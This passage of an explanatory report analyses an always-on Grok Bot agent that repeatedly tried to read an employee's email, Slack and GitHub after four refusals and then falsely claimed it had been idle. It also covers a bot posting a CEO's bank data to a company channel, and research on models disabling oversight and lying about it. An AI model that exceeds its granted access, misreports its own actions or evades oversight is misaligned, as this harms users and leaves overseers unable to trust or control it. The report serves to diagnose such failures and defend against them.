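- Yue was trying to interrupt work in progress, which is what Grok Bot's "Stop now" is for. The NewCore employee had already finished the conversation and needed something that would hold the next morning.

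Yue could also stop the activity by shutting down a machine in her home. Grok Bot runs in Cursor's cloud, so its user cannot stop it that way.

### Was it stored in a shortened form?

If the bot did save a note about the refusals, it might have written "User does not want check-in suggestions," which is shorter than the four messages and close to what the bot had just promised. During the next background turn, the model could follow that note completely and still open the inbox.

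Summaries often lose important details. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang, Hu, Upasani and colleagues studied agents that keep written notes, which a model rewrites as the agents learn. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, one agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens, though it had not been told to discard anything important. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

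An assistant also has to find its saved memories and use them later. *LongMemEval*, by Wu, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), tests assistants with 500 questions about details a user mentioned in earlier sessions, including some that later changed. Commercial chat assistants and long-context models were about 30% less accurate when they had to remember these details over sustained interactions.

Both studies used older models, and neither tested prohibitions. A rule such as "never open my email" may be easier to preserve than a collection of facts, because it is short and obviously important. A vague "no" is harder to preserve than a specific rule, because summarizing it requires deciding what it referred to.

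If this explanation is right, the bot would stop offering check-ins but keep requesting data. Neither Ubergizmo nor Le Fil IA mentions another offer after the bot's reply, which is consistent with the explanation, though the bot had little time to make one. Clearing the conversation would not help either, because a reset keeps the bot's memory, according to xAI, so an inadequate note would remain.

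Changes to the product may have made this kind of failure more likely. In August 2026, xAI advised users to put explicit safety boundaries in the bot's description, a text field that users could fill in and reread. By 12 November, personal bots no longer had this field, and their lasting rules went into memory, where the bot may choose the wording of its own restrictions. Memory has no screen of its own, so users can see that wording only by asking the bot, "What do you remember about me?" It is unclear whether NewCore's bots still had the description field during the five days in question.

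xAI apparently recognises that memory has limits. The same help page advises users to back up safety boundaries with approvals and Auto Review rules, and not to rely on memory alone. A user who had followed this advice would have been better protected, but few people would think to create a security rule after turning down a suggestion.

### Was it present but read too narrowly?

The model may have had all four refusals in its context and still treated reading the accounts as allowed. It must have had at least one of the employee's messages in context, because it was replying to that message when it said it would not set up the check-in or suggest others. If the employee had told it to stop acting on its own, that reply already interpreted the instruction too narrowly, even with the message in context. A later turn with the same text would quite likely have made the same mistake.

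A model can also overlook an instruction that it understood earlier. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers respected preferences that users had stated earlier, using 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. For example, a user might mention being afraid of flying, talk about other things, and then ask for help planning a holiday. For most of the models, accuracy fell below 10% after ten turns of unrelated conversation, or about 3,000 tokens. The preference was still in the context, which was far shorter than the models' limits. Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences improved the results considerably.

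That result is relevant to background check-ins because the platform's prompt probably doesn't mention the user's earlier refusals. Adding "First check whether the user has restricted what you may read" to that prompt might have prevented the requests.

Laban and colleagues found that when instructions were split over several messages, models' best results fell by only about 16%, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models could often still do the task but were much less dependable. Repeating all the earlier information in a final message recovered only some of the loss. If Grok Bot is similar, the same four refusals might stop one background turn and fail to stop the next.

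### Did the platform's prompt take priority?

A model often receives instructions from several parties, and an instruction hierarchy ranks them in case they conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI proposed putting the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and websites last. They trained a model on examples of conflicts to follow the higher-ranking instruction and ignore the lower one, which improved its resistance to attempts to extract the system message by 63%.

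There are good reasons for such a ranking. An agent that reads an email containing the words "forward all invoices to this address" shouldn't treat them as a command. A company may also want to set limits that its employees can't remove, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the firm.

But the ranking can work against the user. Suppose the platform's prompt was "Look through the user's connected apps and see whether anything needs attention," and the user had written "Do not read my email unless I ask." A model that ranks the platform first might open the email. It would be following the hierarchy correctly, and whoever put an optional convenience in a prompt the user couldn't overrule would be at fault.

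Developers can avoid this by letting users turn off background check-ins. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its own rules above those of developers and users, but it also includes defaults that users may change. A background check-in fits among these defaults because it exists for the user's benefit and skipping it harms nobody else.

Models don't follow these rankings very reliably, either. *IHEval*, by Zhang, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested models on 3,538 examples across nine tasks, with and without conflicting instructions. The best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. So knowing Grok Bot's intended ranking would not be enough to tell what it did on a particular morning.

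The platform's prompt probably encouraged the requests. Cursor later named the setting that controls these check-ins "proactive messages", which suggests their purpose is to find something worth telling the user. The calendar, email, Slack and GitHub are obvious places for a model with that task to look.

The model's reply suggests that it interpreted the employee's refusals narrowly. If it took them to cover only scheduled check-ins and further offers, it could open every app and still obey both the employee and the platform. In that case, it did not have to choose the platform over the employee.

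According to xAI, Auto Review takes into account what the user asked for in their own messages. If it was switched on, it let the requests through. It may not have received the refusals, or it may have received them and found nothing that prohibited reading. Either seems more likely than Auto Review detecting a clear ban and still allowing the requests, since its job is to check the agent's actions, not to carry out the check-in. This is weak evidence against the idea that the platform simply outranked the user.

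The best-supported explanation is that the bot read the employee's order narrowly, as its reply shows, at least if the order was a general one. It is much less certain what the background turn then received about the refusals. It may have received the original messages, a short note based on the narrow reading, or nothing.

### The record that would decide

The most useful record would be the exact text the model received at the start of the background turn. If that text did not include the refusals in any form, the model did not have the instruction during that turn. If it included only a note about suggestions, the bot had shortened the instruction. If it included all four messages, the model either read them narrowly or gave the platform's instructions priority over them.

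Someone with that text could distinguish between the last two possibilities by running it again, replacing only the refusals with "Do not read any of my apps." If the requests stopped, the original wording had been too vague for the model. If they continued, the model had probably been following the platform's prompt over the user's instruction. The test would have to be repeated many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

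NewCore's gateway can't supply this record because it receives only the calls that a turn produces. Cursor is better able to provide it. According to xAI, the apps send each request to Cursor's servers, and prompts then go to the company that supplies the model. The text must therefore have existed on those systems at least briefly, but that doesn't mean anyone kept it.

An outside researcher could still learn a lot by extending the dummy-account test to several bots that are identical except for their instructions. The table shows whether the requests would continue under each explanation, assuming that background turns load the bot's memory.

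| What the user tells the bot | Missing from context | Stored in shortened form | Read narrowly | Outranked by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to an offered check-in | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| "Do not read my apps unless I ask" | Continue | Depends on the note | Stop | Continue |
| The same ban, plus "Remember this rule word for word" | Stop | Stop | Stop | Continue |

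The researcher should also ask each bot what it remembers. If the requests continue after the explicit ban and the bot recalls only that the user dislikes suggestions, the shortened note is probably the cause. If the bot repeats the full rule and still sends requests, either the platform's prompt takes priority or background turns don't load memory. Only the text sent to the model could show which.

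## The agent's denial and the records that can check it

When an employee asked the bot about possible access to the accounts, it checked twice and then denied any activity. Le Fil IA gives the answer in French: "Dans la nuit de jeudi à vendredi, j'étais inactif", or "During the night from Thursday to Friday, I was idle." NewCore's gateway log, however, recorded activity by the bot that night. Ubergizmo reports more generally that the bot said it had taken no action.

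The two descriptions are probably of the same exchange. Both are based on NewCore's findings, neither mentions a second conversation, and a bot that says it was idle is also saying it took no action. If there were two exchanges, the bot gave much the same wrong answer in both.

The agent's statement "I was idle" was false, because an agent has to be running to send a request. The employee reportedly asked about access, and the agent had not gained any, so it could accurately have answered, "I did not read any of your data."

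### Was the bot hiding something?

*Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* reports that NewCore found the bot's account of its own actions unreliable. This is a milder charge than concealment, and it fits NewCore's view that the requests came from background turns, which leave nothing in the chat. Le Fil IA adds that the requests were also missing from Grok's own logs, so even an honest search of the chat and logs by the bot would have found no record of them.

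A false denial would be a lie if the bot had information about the requests and meant to mislead. It would be an honest mistake if the bot searched incomplete records, though the bot would also be overconfident if it claimed more than that search could support. A receptionist would make the same mistake if she checked the visitors' book and said that nobody entered the building overnight, when the night staff never sign it. She would also be overconfident if she knew about the night staff.

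The evidence best supports an overconfident mistake of this kind. An empty chat is equally likely whether the bot ran a background check-in or was idle all night, so it doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, and checking it again adds nothing. The bot could have answered, "I can't find any activity in this chat, but automatic check-ins don't appear here, so I can't rule it out."

It is less clear whether the model had the information to give that answer. xAI tells users on its help pages that their primary bot checks in by itself, and it could easily have included the same fact in the bot's instructions. If it did, the model made its denial despite having information that gave reason to doubt it. Otherwise, xAI had built an assistant that answers questions about its own activity without giving it information about how it runs.

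The model could still have lied. If the background turn and the chat share a history that the user can't see, the model may have had its own requests in context when it denied them. Nothing published so far suggests this, and incomplete records explain the denial well enough.

For the employee, the practical result is much the same. Someone who hears that the bot was idle will probably stop looking.

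### How well models report their own actions

*Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025), by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, reports the opposite error. Human testers and automated agents held hundreds of conversations with an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code, sometimes on a laptop of its own. In one conversation, it supplied a large number, called it prime and said it had tested it. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, the model blamed a copying error and claimed to have lost the real prime.

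One of Transluce's suggested causes is relevant to Grok Bot. Models in o3's family reason privately before they answer, and the system removes that reasoning from the context before the next message. If a user then asks how the model got its answer, the model no longer has that reasoning and may produce a plausible account instead of stating that it is missing. o3's account was that it had done the work, but the plausible account for a bot with an empty chat history would be that nothing had happened.

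Models can report their own actions much more accurately when the record is in front of them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a second report stating which instructions it had followed and which it had broken. The training rewarded this report only for honesty, so admitting a violation could not lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. But it was reporting on work it had just done, with the conversation still available, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately a bot could answer on Friday about a turn whose contents may never have reached its chat.

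A complete record doesn't guarantee honesty either. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models a goal and a chance to pursue it covertly, such as by disabling an oversight mechanism. They then asked the models what they had done. OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception on more than 85% of the follow-up questions.

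These rates come from older models too, but the studies show that a denial can come from missing information or from deception. A user who has only the denial can't easily tell which.

### Four records of the same request

To check whether the agent has stopped, a user could look in the chat, the agent's activity log, the connected app's audit log and a gateway's log. The contents of these records would differ considerably in this case.

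| Record | The NewCore requests, which the gateway held | The same requests with no gateway | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Nothing | Nothing | Omits background check-ins |
| Agent's activity log | The call and how it ended, if recording was on | The call and how it ended, if recording was on | Enterprise plan only, and off by default |
| Connected app's audit log | Nothing, because the request never arrived | Possibly a read under the employee's name | Many apps don't log ordinary reads |
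| Gateway's log | The request, its time and its expiry | No log exists | Covers only traffic sent through the gateway |

The agent may have acted even if the chat shows no messages or approval cards, because xAI says most actions run without an approval card.

**The agent's activity log.** Cursor keeps two logs with similar names, and the more obvious one, the audit log, would not have helped much. According to Cursor's *Compliance and Monitoring*, audit logs cover sign-ins, settings and bot configuration but not the bots' actions. They do record when someone creates, changes or deletes a routine, so an administrator could use them to check whether the bot had kept its promise not to set up the check-in.

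According to Cursor, the other log, Action Recording, covers every tool call, its outcome, and the decision that allowed or refused it. It stores only metadata, so an administrator could learn that the bot called an email tool at two in the morning, but not what it searched for. xAI's *Grok Bot security* says that Cursor keeps these events for 90 days and that they don't appear on the audit log page. To receive them, a company has to export them to its own monitoring system.

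Le Fil IA's claim about Grok's own logs means different things depending on whether NewCore had turned on Action Recording. If it was off, the missing entries are to be expected from Cursor's documentation. If it was on, a log meant to include every tool call omitted 31 of them, which would be a more serious fault than the bot's denial. Le Fil IA doesn't say which logs NewCore examined. A customer on the default settings would indeed have depended on the gateway, but a company with Action Recording on should have had a second source.

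The exported data can also help to identify what started a turn. Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference*, a technical list of the exported fields, describes a label for turns that a routine started. An unlabelled turn at night, with no message from the user, would be a good candidate for a background turn. Even without Action Recording, the export includes a record of each call to the language model, with an identifier for the turn. A cluster of those at 3 a.m. would contradict "I was idle", though it wouldn't show that the bot had tried to open anything. (A stray one might be harmless, since generating a bot's avatar also calls a model.)

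Enterprise customers may also be able to capture the text the model received, the record that could best explain why the bot ignored the employee's refusals. Before the model runs, a beta feature called inference hooks sends each request to a security server the customer chooses. xAI designed the feature to allow or deny requests, but a company that runs the server could presumably keep a copy of them. Customers on the cheaper Teams plan get neither the hooks nor the two logs.

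The audit logs at Slack and GitHub could not have recorded the NewCore requests, because the gateway never forwarded them. An empty Slack log would therefore have been consistent with both the bot's denial and NewCore's account.

Even if the requests had succeeded, the logs might contain almost no trace of them. Slack's audit log, a feature for Enterprise customers, mainly records events such as logins, file downloads and app installations, so reading a channel may leave no entry. According to GitHub's documentation, its organisation audit log goes back 180 days but keeps Git events, such as copying a repository, for only seven. To record requests made through GitHub's API, which connected apps use, an enterprise needs a separate streaming option. Google Workspace is more useful because administrators can use its OAuth log to see which app called which Google service on a user's behalf.

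If there is an entry, it may name the employee, because the bot uses the employee's login. The network address might help distinguish the bot from the employee, but only for some of the bot's work. xAI says that the bot's cloud computers share a known range of addresses, which identifies Grok Bot traffic but not the customer. Those computers handle the bot's web browsing, but calls to connected apps on remote servers come from Cursor's servers, so an address outside the range doesn't prove that the employee made the request.

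The gateway's log was the only one of the four records known to contain the requests, and neither the bot nor Cursor maintained it. But a bot can also use a browser on its cloud computer, where the user may have signed in to the same services. If it opened a mailbox there, it would bypass the gateway, as it would by using a built-in plugin. An empty gateway log is therefore good evidence that the bot has stopped only if the gateway is its only way to reach the account.

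### Testing a stop over several days

One night without requests is weak evidence that an agent has stopped. If NewCore's 31 requests came from about eight turns, each bot had roughly 0.8 such turns a day. If those turns occurred independently at that rate, a bot that hadn't changed would still have a chance of e^(−0.8), or about 45%, of making no requests in a day. The chance would fall to about 2% over five days and about 0.4% over seven. A regular timer would make a long gap even less likely, but some check-ins might run only on working days, so a week is a sensible length for the test.

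The dummy-account test can check a stop in six steps. It needs a gateway or another log that the bot doesn't maintain.

1. **Close the other routes.** Connect the dummy accounts only through the gateway, and sign out of them in the bot's browser. Delete or pause every routine, and do the same for any other bots on the account, since they share its connections. Set the gateway to hold requests.
2. **Check that the log works.** Ask the bot to read one calendar event and confirm that the request appears. Without this step, an empty log could simply mean a broken connection.
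3. **Measure a normal week.** Send no messages for seven days and count both the requests and the separate bursts they arrive in. If there are none, the test can't show whether a later instruction has any effect.
4. **Tell the bot to stop.** Save the exact wording, the reply, the time and the app's version number. Note the time zone as well: Cursor's audit log uses UTC, so 1 a.m. on Friday in Tel Aviv appears in winter as 11 p.m. on Thursday.
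5. **Leave it alone for another seven days.** Don't ask how it is getting on, because any message starts a turn. Read the gateway's log instead. A user without Enterprise logs can also look at the usage chart, which xAI's *Settings and notifications* says can show usage by bot or by source. Unexpected usage is a reason to investigate, but a flat chart proves little, since background turns may not count towards it.
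6. **Ask the bot what it did.** Do this only after saving the logs, and compare its answer with them. Then ask it to read another calendar event, to make sure the log was still working at the end.

Even one uninvited request in the second week means the bot is still reading without being asked, whatever it says in step 6. If there are fewer requests than in the first week, the instruction may work some of the time, or the drop may be chance. If there are none, the instruction probably worked for those apps and that version of the product. The test is worth repeating after a major update.

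## xAI's response and the ways to block unrequested access

NewCore reported the requests to Grok Bot's support team on 4 November 2026. Support reportedly answered the next day that the requests came from automatic background checks, which neither users nor administrators could turn off. Ubergizmo doesn't mention this reply, but it reports that users still couldn't disable the behaviour after NewCore's complaint. If the reply is accurate, it is the best evidence that neither a forgotten routine nor an intruder caused the requests. However, the reply went to one customer and presumably became known through NewCore.

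On 12 November, a setting called "Proactive messages" appeared in the Cursor dashboard. It is on by default, and team administrators can turn it off.

Eight days is quick, especially compared with the flaw Profero found, which Kahan reports stayed open for more than 75 days. But a switch for an existing feature is probably much easier to build than a repair to the bot's isolated workspace, and Cursor may have been working on the switch before NewCore complained. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the complaint had some effect.

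xAI has not publicly explained the requests, as far as is known in early December. On 23 November it updated its guide to approvals and privacy, which now has detailed instructions for removing a bot's access but no mention of the new setting.

### What users could have known

xAI published its first Grok Bot help pages on launch day, 11 August, covering messaging, approvals, connectors and routines, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). On 2 September it expanded the page for administrators and security reviewers, as Tech Dev Notes also recorded.

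A copy of Cursor's administrator guide from that day lists many things an administrator can control, including the websites that bots may reach, the sharing of bot templates outside the company, and the handing of coding tasks to other agents. Automatic check-ins are not on the list. One of the guide's security principles is "No access by default", which means a bot can use only the accounts a user or team has granted it. A reviewer could read all this carefully without learning that the bot might use those accounts without being asked.

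The next day, xAI published its article on the design of Grok Bot. The section on work that starts without a prompt lists a schedule, an event and another bot as things that can start a session. A timer on xAI's servers is arguably a schedule, but the article only describes schedules for routines, where the user defines the work. It doesn't describe check-ins that the platform runs by itself.

The article also helps explain why the check-ins were so hard to see. The designers thought AI products made users learn too many concepts, such as permissions and automations. They kept five basic objects, including bots and chats, and left everything else "beneath the interface until the user had a reason to care about it". A user who had refused the bot's requests four times had a reason to care, but xAI had not provided a place to look for the check-ins.

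xAI's own user research might have prompted a different choice. When the designers tried showing a short description of the bot's current action, people wanted to see the other steps too, mainly for reassurance that the work was on track. The animated avatar in the final design suits a user who is waiting for a result, but it gives no account of what the bot did overnight.

xAI seems to have disclosed the practice only partially. The best case for xAI is that the setup notice mentioned connected apps, and the help pages and changelog mentioned automatic check-ins. A user who put all of this together could have guessed what might happen, but that is a poor standard for access to someone's email.

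### The case for letting the bot look

People buy an always-on agent partly so that it will act without being asked. In the design article, xAI criticizes agents that wait for someone to prompt them. One of the article's sample screens shows a bot reporting that three emails are left in the inbox and two need a reply that day, which requires reading the inbox.

Suppose a client writes at 7 a.m. to move a 9 a.m. meeting across town. The user didn't expect this, so they have no routine for it. A bot that happens to look at 7:15 can warn them in time, which it couldn't do if it waited for a message. Users already accept a lot of automatic reading. A mail program fetches new messages every few minutes, and a spam filter reads all of them. Grok Bot's requests would only have read data, and the bot needs permission to change anything.

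These are good reasons to offer check-ins, but weaker reasons to run them without the user's agreement. Routines already provide much of the benefit, and the platform's check-ins add only what users didn't think to ask for. McAteer, an early user who praises the product in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (2026), asked for a daily news brief and set up a bot that looks for new support tickets every 15 minutes. The bot makes 96 checks a day, far more than NewCore's gateway recorded, but he chose the app, the purpose and the interval.

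Background check-ins also lack a safeguard that Cursor relies on heavily. In its administrator guide, Cursor calls the limits in a user's request the strongest boundary on a bot, and says Auto Review checks the bot's actions against that request. A background check-in has no request, so Auto Review has no current task to compare the bot's actions with, though it may still consider earlier messages.

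The requests were for read-only access, but that also carries a risk, because an agent can share what it reads. In October 2026, a Grok Bot agent posted the private finances of Shane Mac, a software company's chief executive, in his company's Slack. Mac had given the agent read-only access to his bank accounts and asked for a monthly report, according to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026). The agent was supposed to send the report only to a group chat of his agents called "My Personal Exec Team". It sent it to a company channel called "Exec-team" instead, where colleagues could see his balance, savings and largest expenses of the month.

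The bank connection worked as intended, since the agent moved no money. The harm came from combining permission to read in one place with permission to post in another. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the cloud computer that the agents shared, while Heaton emphasises their shared connections. Either of these product features would let private information cross from one job to another.

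Mac's case weakens the argument that a bot can safely read anything because changes need approval. A Slack post is a change, and this one went out without Mac noticing the mistake, perhaps because no approval card appeared or because he had allowed such posts earlier. His case doesn't show that background check-ins leak data, because he had asked for the report.

It is debatable whether check-ins should be on by default, but their benefit to other users stopped being relevant once the NewCore employee had refused, whether the refusals were general orders or answers to particular offers. The case for initiative supports a feature that each user can turn off, and when NewCore complained, nobody outside xAI could turn off the check-ins.

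### The "Proactive messages" setting

The most direct remedy is to turn off the new setting. According to Ubergizmo, this prevents bots from running independent check-ins. It should not affect routines or ordinary chat.

The setting's name doesn't make clear what it does. It may stop the server from starting the turn, which would also stop the reads, or it may only stop the bot from writing to the user afterwards, in which case the bot could keep reading with even less sign of activity. Ubergizmo's description suggests the first, but an administrator should confirm this with the week-long test on dummy accounts before relying on the setting.

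The larger problem is that an employee who objects to the check-ins has to persuade an administrator to turn them off, and the administrator may have to decide for the whole team. xAI's settings reference, updated the day after the switch appeared, lists no equivalent among the user's own settings, so someone with a personal subscription and no administrator may have no switch at all. Users have a "Notifications" switch for each bot, but it controls alerts about finished or waiting work, so turning it off could hide a check-in's results without stopping the check-in.

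On the Teams plan, xAI enables Grok Bot for every member by default, so a company can have both the bots and their check-ins running even if its administrators have never opened the dashboard. Administrators who already know about the problem are the most likely to turn the setting off.

It also covers only one source of unrequested reading. A forgotten routine would keep running, and a bot answering a question about lunch could still search the inbox.

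The other controls differ mainly in which reads they block and how much useful work they also block. The table assumes the setting works as Ubergizmo describes.

| Control | Who can use it | Unrequested reads through a plugin | Reads through the bot's browser | Work the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proactive messages" off | Team administrator | Stops those from check-ins | Stops those from check-ins | Continues |
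| Disconnecting the app | User | Stops all | Continue until the user signs out | Stops for that app |
| Turning off the app's reading tools | User | Stops those tools | Continue | Stops where it needs those tools |
| An "Ask first" rule | User | Need approval if the reviewer recognises them | Need approval if the reviewer recognises them | May need approval |
| A gateway that refuses by default | User or company | Need approval if they go through it | Continue | Needs approval |

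### Disconnecting an app

Disconnecting an app stops every bot on the account from using its plugin, whatever started the turn. This is the best choice for an app the bot rarely needs, and for a user who wants certainty today. Mac disconnected his Google account, calendars, banking and payments, according to Heaton.

Disconnecting an app also prevents Grok Bot from doing any work the user requests there. Reconnecting is easy, since McAteer found that it took a search, a click and a normal login. A user could connect Gmail for an afternoon's work and disconnect it in the evening, though few people would keep that up.

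Disconnecting fails when the user closes only one of the routes into an account. xAI's guide describes several steps, and each removes something different:

1. Pause or delete routines that use the app, so that they don't keep trying.
2. Uninstall the plugin, and then revoke its authorisation in the app itself, for example on Google's account page. Revoking should make the token useless even if a copy remains on Cursor's servers.
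3. Sign out of the service in the browser on the bot's cloud computer. That login is separate from the plugin.
4. Delete any sensitive files that the bot saved from the app.

Deleting the bot leaves the shared computer's files and browser logins in place. In an emergency, Cursor advises administrators to terminate the member's cloud computer and end their sessions in the company's login system. But that computer doesn't hold the tokens for connected apps, so terminating it probably won't disconnect Gmail, and an administrator should also revoke the plugin's access.

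A company can also stop employees from connecting an app. Cursor lets administrators allow or block each connector, and a blocked one appears to members as disabled. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 let a company control which outside apps may use its accounts. Heaton warns that in most Microsoft 365 setups, nothing prevents an employee from clicking "Allow".

### Narrower permissions

Users who still want Grok Bot's help can limit what it does inside an app by turning the app's individual tools on or off, according to xAI. Someone who wants help only with writing emails could turn off the tools that search and open them.

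Starting with read-only access, as is usually advised, limits the damage from mistakes, but it would not have stopped any of NewCore's 31 requests. The user has to restrict what the app can read. A calendar permission that shows only when someone is busy would be much safer than one that includes titles, guests and notes. Google offers such a permission, but the app has to request it, and a user can't easily narrow a broader request.

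xAI also recommends service accounts, which are accounts created for a job instead of a person. A company could give the bot a shared mailbox for customer questions and keep it out of the employee's own inbox. Setting one up takes an administrator's time. The account must also be kept separate, because all of a user's bots share one computer and one set of connections. For work that needs its own logins, Cursor advises creating another Cursor user.

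Ordinary permissions specify which data an app may read, but don't require that the user ask for each read. If the bot may search the inbox when the user wants a summary, the same permission lets it search when the user has asked for nothing. Narrowing the permission reduces what an unrequested read can expose, but doesn't make such reads less likely.

Grok Bot's "Ask first" rules come closer to what the employee needed. The user describes an action in plain words, and xAI promises that the bot will always stop for approval when an action matches. For example:

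> Ask first before searching or opening anything in email, calendar, Slack or GitHub, unless my latest message asks for it.

This is free and doesn't require an administrator. It is more dependable than a refusal in the chat because xAI saves the rule to the user's account and passes it to Auto Review, so the bot doesn't have to remember it. It also works at night, because unanswered cards from background work expire.

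The rule's weakness is that Auto Review may misjudge whether a search belongs to something the user requested. xAI advises against relying on Auto Review alone. Without the exception for requested searches, the rule would be easier to apply, but the bot would need approval for every read. The rule has no effect if Auto Review is off, and some teams share rules that replace their members' own.

Pressing "Deny" on a card is a much weaker protection. It stops the bot from trying the action again or asking about it until the user sends another message. If a user denies an email search on Monday night and says good morning on Tuesday, the bot can try the search or ask about it again.

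### A gateway that refuses by default

NewCore's gateway blocked all 31 requests without having to interpret the employee's refusals. Blocking at the gateway works whether the requests come from a background turn, a forgotten routine or a model error, and it works even if xAI's description of its product is wrong.

Okta also sells a comparable gateway, and according to poweredbyai.app, Microsoft has begun adding features for AI agents to Entra, its system for managing company logins. NewCore argues that these companies have added agent features to products built for human employees. That may be true, but NewCore sells a competing product. Docker and IBM publish open-source gateways for MCP. A company using one of those may have to build the approval step itself, and should check that unanswered requests are refused when they expire.

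The extra software brings risks as well as expense. It may hold logins to many employees' accounts, which makes it an attractive target for attackers, and the company running it may be able to see the data that passes through. If it fails, the agents lose access to their apps.

It also fails if the bot can go around it, through a built-in plugin or the browser. Cursor's administrators can close the plugin route by allowing only the gateway's connector. The browser route is harder to close because Cursor's network policy can restrict bots to a list of approved destinations but can't allow the whole web except Gmail. Closing it could therefore limit the bot's web research. The policy takes effect only when a computer is created or restarted.

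### How many approvals a person can handle

The 31 requests over five days come to 6.2 a day, or 3.1 per bot. This is a light burden, and the user can refuse a request by ignoring the alert. If the gateway grouped requests that arrived together, each employee might get less than one alert a day.

If a gateway holds every read for approval, most of its alerts will be for work the user requested. For example, if a user gives a bot ten jobs a day and each needs five reads, the gateway would send 50 alerts for those jobs and about three for unrequested reads. The user would have to approve each of the 50 within three minutes, or the job would stall. McAteer's ticket-checking bot would need at least 96 approvals a day, many of them at night, so it would be useless under this rule.

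In this example, 94% of the alerts deserve approval, so the user would soon expect the next one to deserve it too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may be for sensible actions, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But users rarely find a reason to refuse, and people tend to check less carefully when checking rarely finds a problem.

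Older research on phones and browsers mostly supports this. Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. People do respond to some warnings, and a warning's design and subject considerably affect whether they do.

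Even a fairly careful user would approve some requests by mistake. If NewCore's two employees had answered every alert and refused nine out of ten, about three of the 31 reads would still have gone through. They would have had about a 4% chance (0.9^31) of refusing all 31. The risk would have been lower in practice because some requests came at night and would have expired while the employee slept.

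Grok Bot's own cards carry a further risk, because one hurried press of "Always allow" may affect many later reads.

The best way to keep approvals meaningful is to ask for fewer of them. A company could turn off "Proactive messages", disconnect the apps its bots don't need, and let the gateway allow low-risk reads, such as free and busy times, without approval. It could also give an approved routine standing permission for one narrow job, such as listing new support tickets. The gateway would then hold searches of email, private Slack channels and unreleased code until someone approves them. Each approval alert should name the app and the search terms, because "Grok Bot wants to use Gmail" looks the same whether or not the user asked for the search. The gateway can't determine that even with those details, so the alert has to go to the user.
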